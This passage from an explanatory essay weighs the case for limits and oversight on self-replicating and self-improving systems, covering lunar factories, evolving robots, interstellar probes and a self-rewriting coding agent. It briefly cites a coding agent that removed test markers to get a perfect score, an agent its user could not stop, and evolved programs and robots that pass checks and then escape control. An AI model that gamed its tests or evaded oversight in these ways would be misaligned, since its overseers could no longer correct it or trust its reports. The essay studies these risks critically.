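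The harmless outcome also does not prove that the precautions were a mistake. A small chance of catastrophe can justify a precaution that will probably prove unnecessary, and Grace reports that scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known better. If the danger had been real, the precautions might even have been too weak. The conference relied partly on bacteria that were supposed to be unable to survive outside the laboratory but proved hardier than expected.

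Grace uses an example to show when learning from mistakes works. Suppose an organism escapes from a laboratory about once a month, and better procedures halve the chance of escape. If the organism causes a brief stomach ache, there are half as many outbreaks, and researchers can study each one to improve the procedures further. If the first escape destroys civilisation, the same procedures delay the destruction by only about a month, and nobody is left to learn from it.

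More's principle partly allows for this difference because, according to Econlib's summary, he gives priority to irreversible or persistent harms over temporary ones. A replicator that escapes and keeps copying itself would be a very persistent harm, so a consistent follower of More could accept strict bounds on it. But he also gives priority to more certain threats over less certain ones, and runaway replicators are still mostly hypothetical. The principle doesn't settle which of these priorities comes first. By November 2005, More had revised it to state that the freedom to innovate also brings responsibilities.

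It also matters who is harmed while developers learn from their mistakes. Holbrook and Briggle (2013), in *Knowing and acting*, point out that companies that pollute get the benefits of acting early without bearing the full harm from the contamination. People whose water is at risk may prefer to wait for better evidence. A project that releases replicators could divide gains and losses the same way, and the people who bear the losses may never have agreed to the experiment.

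Asilomar was an easier case than a self-improving AI system because the work moved more slowly. Biologists could discuss the results of their experiments before starting the next ones, while the coding agent could rewrite itself many times between two meetings of a review committee.

### People have lived with replicators before

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, points out that people have always lived among replicators such as horses, insects, bacteria and viruses. Almost all our food comes from things that reproduce. Brewers and cheesemakers depend on microbes, and in 1982 the drug company Eli Lilly began using engineered bacteria to make human insulin. The charity Heifer Project gives poor families livestock, which is useful partly because the animals have young. Freitas and Merkle conclude that people have balanced risk and reward successfully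 and will probably continue to.

Smallpox and plague are also replicators, and their history is less encouraging. Ecoffet and colleagues find mixed evidence in attempts to control other organisms. Breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations, which suggests that people can reshape what evolution has produced. But "killer bees" came from an attempt to increase honey production, and the cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the problem they were meant to solve. The successes mostly involve organisms whose breeding or surroundings people control, as Boudry and Friederich's account of domestication would predict.

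Freitas and Merkle use their argument from familiarity to oppose a ban on all replicators, but they still want the law to prohibit any physical replicator that is not "inherently safe". An inherently safe replicator, as they define it, cannot survive mutation or evolve, and does not compete with living things for resources.

Lewis also objects to a ban. He calls escaped self-replicating assemblers a "red herring" and considers the intelligence that controls the machines more important than the machinery for copying. He quotes Martine Rothblatt, who complained that nearly half of the Foresight Guidelines dealt with self-replication, even though they seemed to treat it as unnecessary and uneconomic. She proposed a treaty that would give one international organisation the exclusive right to produce replicators. The inventor Ray Kurzweil added that any defence against hostile replicators would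 need replicators of its own, so a complete ban could leave defenders without them.

Rothblatt's plan would still impose a bound by limiting who may build replicators, and that bound would be severe for everybody outside the organisation. Kurzweil could be right about a very fast outbreak, but Freitas's proposed fleet for clearing robots out of the air did not replicate, though it had to be large and ready in advance. A defensive replicator could start small, but its owners would need a reliable way to stop it from becoming a second outbreak.

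The Palisade experiments support Lewis's point about intelligence, since the same copying task gave very different results depending on the model's skill and whether it refused. But when people aren't sure how an intelligent system will behave, controls on copying are still useful because they limit how many copies can behave badly.

### Artificial descendants with their own values

Some writers question whether people should want to control AI permanently. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring and expected them to surpass and eventually replace us. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that our biological descendants will also have values we would find strange, so a change of values is a poor reason to single out artificial descendants. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, said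 in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for AI to succeed humanity and not resist it.

Human evolution offers some support for this view. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that evolution rewarded our ancestors only for surviving and reproducing, yet people use birth control and care about justice, art and ideas. They argue that nearly everything of moral worth in human life comes from going beyond what evolution rewarded. If something had held our ancestors strictly to reproduction, much of this would have disappeared as inefficient. An artificial mind might also be better for outgrowing the incentives of its training. They add that if some moral claims are objectively true, which philosophers dispute, capable reasoners could be more likely to agree on them.

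The same history looks different to a system's designers, because humans departed from the one thing evolution rewarded, and an artificial mind could likewise depart from what its makers cared about most, including their own survival. Ecoffet and colleagues discuss the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent with any level of ability could have almost any goal. A brilliant machine might devote itself to making paperclips while fully understanding that the goal is trivial, and it would be as much our descendant as the machines Moravec hoped for.

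Hanson's comparison shows at most that some change in values is acceptable. People can accept that their grandchildren will disagree with them without accepting every possible successor, and nothing built into an unbounded process makes good successors more likely. If artificial descendants compete for resources outside human control, selection favours whatever helps them spread, which may have little to do with art or justice. Handing over control would also be very hard to reverse. Even people who welcome artificial successors therefore have good reason to find out what they are like before handing over control.

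### Rivals who accept no limits

A bound may fail because some developers ignore it. If careful developers slow down, careless ones could take the lead. More warns that some developers would never show their work to the United Nations, and that global regulation could impose the most restrictive policies on everyone else. He suggests industry standards, self-regulation, public report cards and pressure from investors instead.

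Some arithmetic shows how little one developer can achieve alone. Suppose that five companies each have an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a serious accident in a year. The chance of at least one accident is

$$1-(1-0.05)^5\approx 22.6\%$$

If one company stops, the total chance of an accident falls to 18.5 per cent. But if that company was the most careful, with only a 1 per cent chance of an accident, the total was 19.4 per cent to begin with, so it falls by less than one percentage point, and the four less careful companies have the market to themselves.

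In the same example, if a shared bound cut each of the five companies' chance to 1 per cent, the total would fall to 4.9 per cent. The danger of acting alone is therefore a reason to seek agreement before concluding that bounds are useless.

A company can accept some bounds without losing its lead. For example, it can forbid its coding agent to copy itself onto other people's computers without making the agent worse at programming. The argument that bounds let rivals get ahead applies mainly to those that slow useful work, such as a limit on the number of rewrites per day. Even where a bound does slow work, being first is worth less if the winner can't control what it has built.

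Asilomar is an example of rivals agreeing to hold back. Scientists in a fast-moving, competitive field all observed the halt, and many of the field's leading figures had signed the call for it. Grace lists the size of the field and the cooperation of funding bodies among the factors that seemed to matter. AI developers would find it harder to do the same because they work in many companies and countries, far more money is involved, and anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model without asking a funding body.

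### When a project changes faster than anyone planned

Suppose the coding agent's owners expect its score to rise from 20 to 30 per cent in six months. Instead it reaches 60 per cent in three weeks, and the programmers can no longer follow about half of its rewrites. As far as anyone can tell, it has done no harm. The owners have to decide whether to let it continue.

Defenders of continuing can correctly say that speed is not itself a harm. When an agent improves faster than expected, the only clear failure is the forecast, and forecasts of AI progress are often wrong. Nobody would cancel a vaccine because it was ready early. By stopping, the owners would also lose further improvements and a chance to learn why the agent sped up. Kevin Kelly, who writes The Technium, adds that standing still in a fast-changing environment has hidden disadvantages that may only show later. For example, a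 company that stopped updating its security software while attackers improved theirs would soon be easier to attack.

The defender can also argue that people will solve problems as they appear. Hughes and colleagues suggest that, because nobody can predict new knowledge, some problems may be unavoidable but solvable once they arise. They want safety measures that adapt and get stronger with each failure. A more capable agent could help by finding faults that its owners would miss.

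This defence is reasonable for some projects, but the surprise itself weakens it. Suppose that the owners were 90 per cent sure they understood their system. If they did, a jump this large had only a 5 per cent chance of happening, and if they did not, it had a 50 per cent chance. After the jump, the probability that they understand the system is

$$\frac{0.9\times0.05}{0.9\times0.05+0.1\times0.5}\approx 47\%$$

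The inputs are invented, but any similar numbers would lower the owners' confidence. The owners should also be less confident in safeguards they designed from the same understanding.

For the owners to solve problems as they appear, they also have to fix them at least as fast as new ones arrive. Let $\lambda$ be the average number of new problems a month and $\mu$ the number that the team can fix. If problems arrive at random, vary in difficulty and the team deals with them one at a time, a standard result from the mathematics of queues gives the average time between a problem's arrival and its repair:

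$$W=\frac{1}{\mu-\lambda}\ \text{months, if } \mu>\lambda$$

The table shows the result for a team that can fix five problems a month.

| New problems a month | Average time until a problem is fixed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10 days |
| 4 | 1 month |
| 4.8 | 5 months |
| 6 | No stable average, because the backlog grows by about one problem a month |

If the number of new problems doubles from two to four a month, each one lasts three times as long. At six a month, the team never catches up, even though it knows how to solve every problem. The owners could ask the agent to help, and if repairs sped up as much as the changes did, problems would last no longer than before. But the owners would be relying on the agent to check its own work, which is risky, as shown by the agent that got a perfect score by removing the markers.

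The formula also assumes that problems can wait to be fixed. A bug in a private copy of the code can wait, but a copy that has spread to other people's computers may do permanent damage before anyone deals with it. The owners therefore need to notice a serious problem while it can still be contained, and be able to stop the agent at that point. Neither is guaranteed. In one OpenClaw case the user could not stop the agent, and in the other people took two weeks to notice the change.

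Some projects come much closer to meeting these conditions than others. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran in sandboxes with time limits, and its archive let researchers trace a suspicious score to a particular edit. If it had improved ten times as fast as expected, they could probably have let it run a little longer and then read through the changes. Morris could not stop his worm after releasing it, and the people who had to repair the damage had never agreed to take part.

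In *Decision Points*, Evans and colleagues (2025) consider how biologists could draw a clear line for risky research and set points for reassessment. Their example comes from human gene editing, where researchers may alter cells in a living person as long as later generations do not inherit the changes. The owners of a self-improving agent could draw a similar line at the edge of its sandbox. They could let the agent keep improving inside the sandbox and review that decision before any new version runs elsewhere.

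The owners of a coding agent could also pause it. They could save its files, study the rewrites they don't understand, and resume a month later from exactly the same point, whereas a halted factory on the Moon may break down while it stands idle. The lost month would matter a great deal if a rival were close behind, and much less otherwise.

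## The case for explicit bounds and oversight

The coding agent's owners can pause it because it is still inside its sandbox. Supporters of explicit bounds worry about systems that have left the sandbox, or that change too fast for anyone to pause them in time. They usually argue from four premises:

1. Once a replicator is loose, its makers may be unable to recall it.
2. People who build an evolving or self-improving system design the process, not the products that come out of it.
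3. Harm can grow faster than people react.
4. People can regain a missed benefit later, but they can't regain a lost world.

They conclude that makers should set limits before the process starts, and that people should oversee it while it runs.

The first three premises are empirical, and they hold for some systems but not others. Morris could not recall his worm, although Shoch and Hupp had been able to recall theirs. Slammer spread too fast for people to stop it, but lunar factories would probably leave people time to react. Physical replicators that evolve might be the hardest to recall. In *The Next Evolution*, Taylor and Dorin compare them to invasive species and expect them to be worse, because they could deprive living things of matter, energy and space while sharing no biochemistry with them. They also think large machines of this kind are the replicators least likely to appear soon.

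The fourth premise mixes fact and value. As a statement of fact it is not quite true, since people who die waiting for a cure never regain it. The value judgement concerns how much weight a permanent loss deserves against a delayed gain. Suppose that a technology would supply a share $g$ of everything people value in each later year, that $N$ years of the future are at stake, and that waiting a year to study the risks would cut the chance of losing everything by $\Delta p$. Waiting costs $g$ years' worth of value and saves $N\,\Delta p$ years' worth, so it is worthwhile if

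$$\Delta p>\frac{g}{N}$$

With $g=0.5$, someone who counts only the next 50 years should wait if waiting cuts the risk by more than 1 percentage point. For someone who counts the next 1,000 years, the threshold is 0.05 points. These two people could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether to wait. But the size of the reduction, $\Delta p$, is an empirical matter, and a year of waiting doesn't reduce the risk if nobody learns anything during it.

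### Designing the process instead of the product

In ordinary engineering, people design a robot for a particular job. *Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this with "second-order engineering", in which people design a system that designs the robots. Eiben also worked with Ellery on the lunar machine.

The robots would reproduce in two steps. First, a computer writes a specification for a new robot by randomly changing one parent's specification or mixing two parents' specifications. Industrial arms then build the robot from 3D-printed body parts and ready-made chips, batteries and motors. Robots that work well are more likely to become parents. People write the rules for mutation, mixing and assembly, but they don't choose the individual designs.

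Evolution produces many failures for each success, so a facility that evolves robots would turn out large numbers of arbitrary designs. If one design in a thousand is dangerous, an engineer who designs one robot a year will probably never make a dangerous one, but a facility that builds 20 new designs a day will make one about every 50 days. Some of evolution's largest steps also occur when an existing feature acquires a new function, and these steps are especially hard to predict.

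Eiben and colleagues describe three risks:

- Multiplication: the robots reproduce until they exhaust local space, energy or materials. They could resemble a plague of locusts, in which no single insect matters much.
- Maladaptation: the robots get better at their task in a way that harms people, for example by cutting up car tyres for the rubber. Selection rewards success at the task and ignores the tyres.
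- Domination: the robots become so much better than people at judging situations that they end up arranging our lives, as parents do for children. People would lose some of their autonomy even if nobody got hurt.

The evidence for these risks is uneven. Computer worms have already multiplied out of control, and Sims's falling creatures are a harmless case of maladaptation. Domination has no comparable precedent, so the argument that it is a risk depends on analogy. Uncontrolled reproduction and maladaptation don't require intelligent machines, and Eiben's team points out that ants and wasps achieve a great deal together with little individual intelligence.

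The premise about design applies less fully to the coding agent. Its owners don't choose its rewrites, but they can read each one before it runs. Eiben and colleagues suggest a similar check for robots, in which people inspect a new specification and destroy it if it fails a safety test. Such checks give the makers back some control, but only over dangers they can recognise by reading the code or specification.

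### Whether every civilisation would hold back

A long dispute about space travel tests whether restraint can be universal and lasting. In 1980 Frank Tipler argued that any civilisation able to communicate between the stars would eventually build self-replicating space probes. Each probe would mine the planets or asteroids it reached, build copies of itself and send them to other stars. According to *More Recent Developments*, Tipler thought a single probe would give its owners the resources of a whole solar system. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) cites estimates that such probes could fill the Galaxy in 4 million to 300 million years. The Galaxy is more than 10 billion years old and we see no probes, so Tipler concluded that no other such civilisations exist.

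The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman answered in 1983 that a prudent civilisation would never build self-replicating probes, because a mutation might lead them to destroy their makers or reproduce without limit. According to *Cosmological thinking* (2010), Sagan and Newman calculated that unchecked exponential growth could convert the entire mass of the Galaxy into probes within 2 million years. Growing from one 1,000-tonne probe to the mass of the Galaxy's stars in that time takes about 116 doublings, or one every 17,000 years, which is not an extreme rate. But the probes would also have to take stars apart, which nobody has shown to be possible, so the figure illustrates exponential growth better than it predicts the probes' behaviour. Centauri Dreams, a blog about interstellar flight, notes that Sagan and Newman assumed much faster replication than Tipler did.

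Tipler had conceded that mutation was a danger, but he thought engineers could prevent it. Wiley builds on this reply by suggesting that a probe could compute a checksum, a short number that changes if the instructions change, and refuse to start a copy whose checksum is wrong. He also compares the probes to cells. Filling the Galaxy takes roughly 100 billion copies, while a human body undergoes about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime. If copying probes were only as reliable as dividing cells, the risk of a "cancer" in one mission would be about 1/100,000 of one person's risk.

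About two in five people in rich countries get cancer, which would put the risk of a cancerous mission at roughly 1 in 250,000. But many civilisations might send probes, and Wiley's assumptions allow for anything from 10,000 to 100 billion missions in the Galaxy's history. A cancerous mission would be unlikely among 10,000, but there would be about 400,000 of them among 100 billion. Unlike a tumour, a runaway population of probes does not die with its host. Preventing such failures at the high end would require deliberate engineering to be many orders of magnitude more reliable than biology, which Wiley expects it to be.

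His estimate of how many probes should have arrived also shows how widespread restraint would have to be. He multiplies four quantities:

$$N_r=N_s\cdot f_r\cdot n_r\cdot G_r$$

Here $N_r$ is the number of probes that reach each star, $N_s$ the number of societies that ever arise, $f_r$ the fraction that launch probes, $n_r$ the number of missions each sends, and $G_r$ the fraction of the Galaxy each mission reaches. His lowest values, apart from $f_r$, are 100,000 societies, one mission each and 1 per cent of the Galaxy. Then $N_r=1{,}000f_r$, so even then, 999 in every 1,000 societies would have to refrain from launching probes for us to expect no more than one here. With his highest values, a single launch by any of 10 billion societies would bring probes to every star.

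Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, extends the calculation beyond our Galaxy. He supposes that galaxies occasionally launch something that spreads at a tenth of the speed of light and leaves no room for new observers. After allowing for cosmic expansion, he finds that half the universe would be full by now if about one galaxy in a million had ever done so. About ten times as many launches would fill 99.9 per cent. Kipping also reports a general objection, which other astronomers call the "monocultural fallacy", to explanations that need every civilisation to make the same choice.

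The absence of probes is poor evidence about whether other civilisations have chosen not to launch them. There may be no other civilisations. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that copying errors would build up until the probes broke down, which would keep them close to home even if nobody restrained them. Robert Freitas argued in 1983 that the observations rule out only greedy, conspicuous civilisations. And if probes had filled most of the universe, observers could still arise only in the parts the probes hadn't reached, so our own existence can't show that nobody launched any.

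Restraint could also mean building replicators carefully instead of not building them. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) predicts that a strategic AI would treat uncontrolled replication as a major risk and would therefore expand slowly and keep its copying auditable. Such an expansion might be hard for us to see.

Humans are the only technological civilisation we can study, and some of us are already trying to build replicators. *Self-replicating the Hart-Tipler argument against the existence of extraterrestrial intelligence* treats this as evidence against the idea that every civilisation would refrain from building them, since we have no reason to think we are unusual. However, these researchers want machines that make useful things on the Moon, not machines that would consume the Galaxy.

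A bound that applies only on Earth would be easier to enforce than the one Sagan and Newman described, because it has to cover just one planet, where governments can inspect factories and punish people who break the rules. But as with theirs, one failure may be enough to defeat it. If a worldwide agreement has a 1 per cent chance of breaking down each year, it has only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. Prudence can delay a failure, but supporters of bounds also need a way to detect a violation and respond to it.

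### From giving up the research to auditing it

People who accept the four premises still want very different responses. The most sweeping demand came from Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), a *Wired* essay, he argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics share a danger that nuclear weapons lack, because their products might copy themselves. These technologies also depend more on knowledge than on rare materials, so small groups could misuse them. Joy called for "relinquishment", meaning giving up technologies that are too dangerous and limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. He was encouraged by the American decision to abandon biological weapons, and he wanted inspections and a scientists' code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath.

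Relinquishment would prevent accidents that a narrower rule might miss, but people would have to decide which knowledge is dangerous before they had it. The same research might also be needed for defence. Relinquishment also achieves little once knowledge is public. For example, a government that closes a laboratory still can't recall every copy of an open-weight model.

Freitas and Merkle want to ban physical replicators that are not inherently safe, but not knowledge about replicators. According to *More Recent Developments*, they suggest making a replicator safe by keeping its instructions or raw materials under human control. They would let a factory that meets this standard copy itself as many times as its owners want.

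*Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers of open-ended AI should combine oversight with constraints, and that governments should require audits once the systems are capable enough. It does not call for a general ban. It defines safety as the ability to identify, assess and reduce risks, because an open-ended system has no complete specification against which to check for errors.

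The table shows roughly how each demand would apply to three projects.

| | Lunar factory | Programs evolving in a sealed simulation | Coding agent that rewrites itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | Do not build it, and probably stop the research | Stop if the knowledge would help people build dangerous replicators | Probably stop if it could spread by itself |
| Freitas and Merkle | Build it only if it cannot evolve or compete with living things | Outside the ban, which covers physical machines | Outside the ban |
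| Sheth and colleagues | Mostly outside their proposal, unless it keeps inventing new designs | Allow it, with oversight that suits the risk | Allow it, with oversight, constraints and audits |

People who support "bounds" in general can therefore still disagree about which research should continue. Sheth's team and Joy would both count as supporters, but Sheth's team wants to continue some of the research that Joy might have stopped.

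Sheth and colleagues also argue that an open-ended system can't be fast, novel and safe all at once. They present this as a diagram, not a proof, but the time people need for checking gives some support to the idea. Suppose that a system produces $s$ new versions a week, each takes $h$ hours to check, and the overseers have $H$ hours. They can check everything only if

$$s\cdot h\le H$$

Reviewers with 100 hours a week can check 100 routine changes to a self-improving system if each takes an hour. If the changes become more novel and take five hours each, the reviewers can check only 20. They then have to slow the system down, limit it to less novel changes, or let some changes through unchecked.

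The limit is somewhat flexible. Sheth's team suggests layers of oversight, in which an automatic monitor that uses little compute checks every change and refers doubtful ones to people. If it refers one change in 20, the same overseers can handle 20 times as many changes. They then depend on the monitor to detect dangerous changes, which is hardest when a change is unlike any before it.

### Four ways that bounds can disappoint

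Some bounds can be set even if, as critics of bounds say, nobody knows what an open-ended system will produce. The owners of the coding agent can cap its copies at the number their staff could inspect and clean up in a day, whatever those copies do. Bounds on invention are harder to set. Sheth and colleagues propose rejecting new artifacts that differ too much from earlier ones, which requires a way to measure the difference. They suggest that a language model could measure it in complex fields, but the bound would then depend on the quality of the model's judgement.

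A bound can also give false assurance. Suppose that each run of a system has a 2 per cent chance of a serious accident, and a new limit halves it. Over ten runs, the chance of at least one accident would fall from 18 per cent to about 10. But if the limit makes the owners feel so safe that they do 30 runs, the chance is

$$1-(1-0.01)^{30}\approx 26\%$$

and the project is more dangerous than before. This is a reason to limit the total amount of activity as well as the risk of each run, and to tell people what a limit has not been designed to stop.

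The third complaint is that bounds restrain only people who accept them. The dispute about space probes supports this complaint, because one reckless civilisation could undo the caution of all the others. Voluntary bounds still prevent accidents among those who accept them, and many accidents, like Morris's, are caused by people who meant no harm. They can also make violations easier to spot, since an unregistered factory stands out more if most factories register. Neither benefit helps much against someone determined to hide, which is why Sheth's team wants audits to be mandatory.

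Finally, a system may find a way around its bounds. Ofria's programs in Avida evolved to pass his test and then copied themselves quickly outside it. Eiben and colleagues describe how robots might do something similar. Overseers would lose track of any robots that stopped sharing data about their activities. People might give extra energy to robots with big eyes or appealing sounds, let them reproduce, or hesitate to switch them off. The robots would not have to plan any of this, because those that happened to escape control would leave more offspring.

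Eiben and colleagues conclude that people would have to keep adjusting the controls, as in an arms race. A bound for an evolving system therefore needs continual maintenance, and a developer who plans only for installing it will sooner or later have an outdated one. A system that can't vary mostly avoids this problem, because it produces no new variants that could get around the bound.

Sheth and colleagues acknowledge two further objections. The first is that today's open-ended systems are too weak to do much harm, so strict safety work could wait. This is a fair reason to keep the rules light for a harmless simulation, but a poor one for postponing the research, because safeguards take time to build and the systems may improve first. The second is that open-ended systems are inherently uncontrollable, which makes safety measures futile. If that were true of a system that could cause great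 damage, it would be a reason not to build it.

### Why bounds and oversight need each other

A bound without oversight usually fails because its designers overlooked something. The Xerox worm's limit counted the wrong thing, and nobody was awake to notice. The coding agent might stay within a cap of five copies while filling each of them with faulty code. Because the bound is working as designed, it triggers no alarm. A bound can also go out of date, for example if computers become powerful enough for one copy to do the work that once took a hundred.

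Oversight without a bound fails when the overseers notice a problem but can't act in time or can't agree on what to do. A fast-growing population can multiply a millionfold while they deliberate, unless a cap holds it at, say, 100. The overseers still have to work out what is wrong, but the bound keeps the damage small enough for their decision to matter.

People may also be reluctant to act. A company that earns money from a system has a reason to read an ambiguous warning as harmless. Eiben and colleagues add that people might come to see evolving robots as a form of life and object to the kill switch on moral grounds, though they do not settle whether those people would be right. If everyone accepts a limit beforehand, they at least don't have to settle that question in an emergency.

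It can also be unclear who is responsible for what a robot does if its ancestors came from random changes. Eiben and colleagues adopt a standard from earlier work on autonomous machines. The system has to follow human interests, and at least one person has to understand both how it works and what is morally at stake. They admit that nobody yet understands robot evolution well enough to meet the second requirement. Without that understanding, an overseer can monitor the system's measurements but may not know which ones to worry about, so the bounds have to be tighter.

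### Closed environments and limits that loosen

Some proposals keep the search open-ended but confine it to a simulation. Programs can vary and compete freely there, while people decide what leaves it. Sheth and colleagues suggest building simulations realistic enough for a system to try risky actions there first. In *The Next Evolution*, Taylor and Dorin also suggest using evolving software to test measures meant to stop physical replicators from evolving. If programs keep getting around a proposed safeguard, engineers can find out before relying on it in a machine.

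This arrangement can turn second-order engineering back into ordinary engineering. If a simulation evolves an unusual design for a digging robot, engineers can study that one design for a year and build it without any means of reproduction, leaving the evolutionary process in the simulation. The arrangement works less well if the product is a learning system, because it can keep changing after it leaves the simulation.

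Closed environments also have drawbacks. Tierra's programs stopped producing much that was new, perhaps because their world was too simple, and a richer simulation takes more work to build and seal. A design that works in simulation may also fail on real soil. Software can still do physical damage. *The Next Evolution* gives the example of Stuxnet, a computer worm believed to have damaged equipment at Iranian nuclear plants.

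Another approach is to start with strict limits and loosen them in stages as evidence comes in, as biologists did after Asilomar. Sheth's team proposes a version of this for open-ended AI, a "complexity budget" that caps how complicated new artifacts may be. Overseers would raise the cap when they could understand what the system was producing and lower it when they couldn't.

The amount of evidence needed depends on how far the limit moves. If a system completes $n$ independent runs without an accident, the highest accident rate $p$ that is still reasonably consistent with the record, at the usual 95 per cent level, comes from

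$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 100 runs without an accident, the true accident rate could still be 3 per cent. That may be good enough for an owner who does ten runs a month and can repair the damage. But if the owner wants to do 1,000 runs a month, the same rate could mean 30 accidents a month. To be confident of no more than one a month on average, the owner would first need about 3,000 runs without an accident.

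The calculation assumes that the system stays the same. A standard-replicator, which copies itself exactly, can build up a record of clean runs, and its owners can reasonably allow it more copies. If a system keeps changing, its record is less relevant because most of the clean runs belong to earlier versions. Its overseers have to keep testing new versions, and the passage of time gives them less reason to loosen the limits.

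For physical replicators, the stages have a natural order. *More Recent Developments* describes a 2013 proposal by Philip Metzger and colleagues for lunar industry that begins with equipment that is operated from Earth and cannot fully copy itself. Each generation would make more of its own parts, until the industry could sustain itself. For most of that time, people on Earth could stop the growth by withholding parts. The last step to self-sufficiency removes that option, so it should require much stronger evidence than the earlier steps.

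## Limits built into the system

People on Earth could stop a lunar industry by withholding parts, but only if its designers had made it depend on them. Engineers have proposed building many such limits into a replicator before it makes its first copy. Some restrict copying directly, while others restrict the materials a machine can get, the changes it can pass on, what it can learn or how long it lasts.

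### Limits on copying

One way to control copying is to build machines that cannot copy themselves. Eiben's EvoSphere, a plan for a habitat of evolving robots, relies on a single production centre. As Ellery and Eiben describe it, a "birth clinic" builds each robot, which then learns to control its body in a nursery. Computers can freely mix and alter the robots' specifications, but only the clinic can turn a specification into a robot.

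This lets the designs change as much as evolution allows, while the population grows no faster than the clinic can build. By contrast, the lunar machine that Ellery and Eiben are designing can multiply, but its copies should all keep the same design.

Eiben and colleagues suggest that a centre's staff could also count the robots, cap daily production, test each new robot before releasing it, and use a kill switch to shut the centre down. The switch stops further evolution, but robots already outside keep running. The cap keeps their number predictable. If a centre builds 20 robots a day and its staff take three weeks to notice a fault in all of them, they have 420 faulty robots to collect.

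The robots might find another way to reproduce. Eiben's team calls this the "Jurassic Park scenario" and thinks it very unlikely, but suggests also limiting some essential ingredient in case it happens. Designers could also give the robots goals that would not lead them to reproduce outside the centre. Evolution might remove those goals, so the staff would have to check that every new robot still had them.

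In the broadcast architecture, machines build copies of themselves without carrying the plans. The owner would keep the plans, which the machine in von Neumann's design carries on a tape. A central computer works out each step and sends simple instructions, such as moving an arm one nanometre to the left, to a large number of constructors. Ralph Merkle, quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, called these constructors "gutless wonders" because they can do little except receive and follow such instructions.

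*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* compares the central computer to the nucleus of a living cell, which sends chemical messages to as many as ten million ribosomes, the much simpler structures that make proteins. Constructors that don't store their own plans can be smaller, and they have no blueprint that a copying error could alter. Their owner can switch all of them to a new product by changing the transmission, and they stop when it ends.

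Broadcasting works best when every machine needs the same instruction at the same moment, as in a tank of purified chemicals. Lunar diggers would each face different rocks, so they would need either separate instructions or some control of their own. A mistake in the transmission, or an attacker who takes over the transmitter, can affect every machine at once. Designers might also add memory so that work can continue when the signal drops out. But a machine that stores the whole sequence has a blueprint, so its owner can no longer stop it by ending the broadcast.

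### Limits on materials

In the vitamin architecture, a replicator makes most of its own parts but needs a few that only people can supply. Biologists have used the same idea. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes gut bacteria engineered to lack the gene for making thymidine, a building block of DNA. The gut supplies thymidine, but bacteria that escape the gut die within 72 hours.

This limits where the bacteria can live, but not how many there are, because the gut supplies the ingredient. To control numbers, owners need a vitamin that doesn't occur in nature and that they can ration. Rationing may be hard if each copy needs very little. Freitas and Merkle's unbuilt design for a molecular assembler needs about a dozen vitamin molecules containing silicon and tin for each new device. If one such molecule weighs 1,000 times as much as a hydrogen atom, a single gram is enough for about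 $5\times10^{19}$ copies, so a spill too small to notice could supply an enormous population.

Ellery and Eiben's lunar kill switches involve much larger quantities of material. People on Earth would control the supply of salt, and a central facility near the Moon's south pole would control the supply of asteroid metals. Without those metals, the machines couldn't make tool steel, light sensors, several kinds of magnet or the electron-emitting parts of vacuum tubes, so new machines would have no working motors or electronics.

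Neither switch turns off a machine that is already running. The machines also recycle much of their salt and may hold stocks of it, so copying would continue for a while after the last delivery. If each of $N$ machines holds enough for $k$ copies, the population can still grow to

$$N(1+k)$$

If 1,000 machines each have enough salt for three copies, their number can still grow to 4,000 after deliveries stop. Owners who want to be able to stop replication quickly by withholding salt should therefore deliver enough for only one copy at a time, although a late supply rocket would then halt production.

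Ellery and Eiben took the idea of layered safeguards from the Royal Navy's defence of ships against aircraft. If two kill switches each have a 10 per cent chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is only 1 per cent. But the same event could defeat both switches. For example, one company might control both the salt and the metals and refuse to close a profitable industry. The chance that both fail would then be close to 10 per cent. The salt switch also depends on location, and Ellery and Eiben note that it would not work on Mars.

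### Limits on heredity

Limiting how many copies a self-replicating machine can make does not stop it from passing on changes to its design. To prevent this in space probes, Wiley suggests a checksum that stops altered copies from starting.

Suppose that a blueprint has $10^9$ bits and that each bit has a $10^{-12}$ chance of changing when a machine copies it. On average there are

$$10^9\times10^{-12}=10^{-3}$$

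errors per copy, so about one copy in 1,000 is altered. If the population makes 2.4 million copies, roughly the total in Ellery and Eiben's thirteen-generation calculation, about 2,400 will have new errors. A 64-bit checksum has $2^{64}$ possible values. If an altered blueprint is equally likely to produce any of them, it matches the correct one with probability $2^{-64}$, and the expected number of altered copies that pass is

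$$2{,}400\times2^{-64}\approx1.3\times10^{-16}$$

The result depends little on the error rate. Ellery and Eiben report that space systems routinely achieve $10^{-9}$ errors per bit and that $10^{-15}$ would be desirable.

| Chance of error per bit | Altered copies out of 2.4 million | Expected number that pass the checksum |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-9}$ | 1.5 million | $8\times10^{-14}$ |
| $10^{-12}$ | 2,400 | $1.3\times10^{-16}$ |
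| $10^{-15}$ | 2.4 | $1.3\times10^{-19}$ |

At the highest error rate, the machines would have to reject most of their copies, but they would almost certainly catch every faulty one. Without a checksum, errors also build up from one generation to the next. At the middle error rate, a machine ten generations after the first has about a 1 per cent chance of carrying at least one error.

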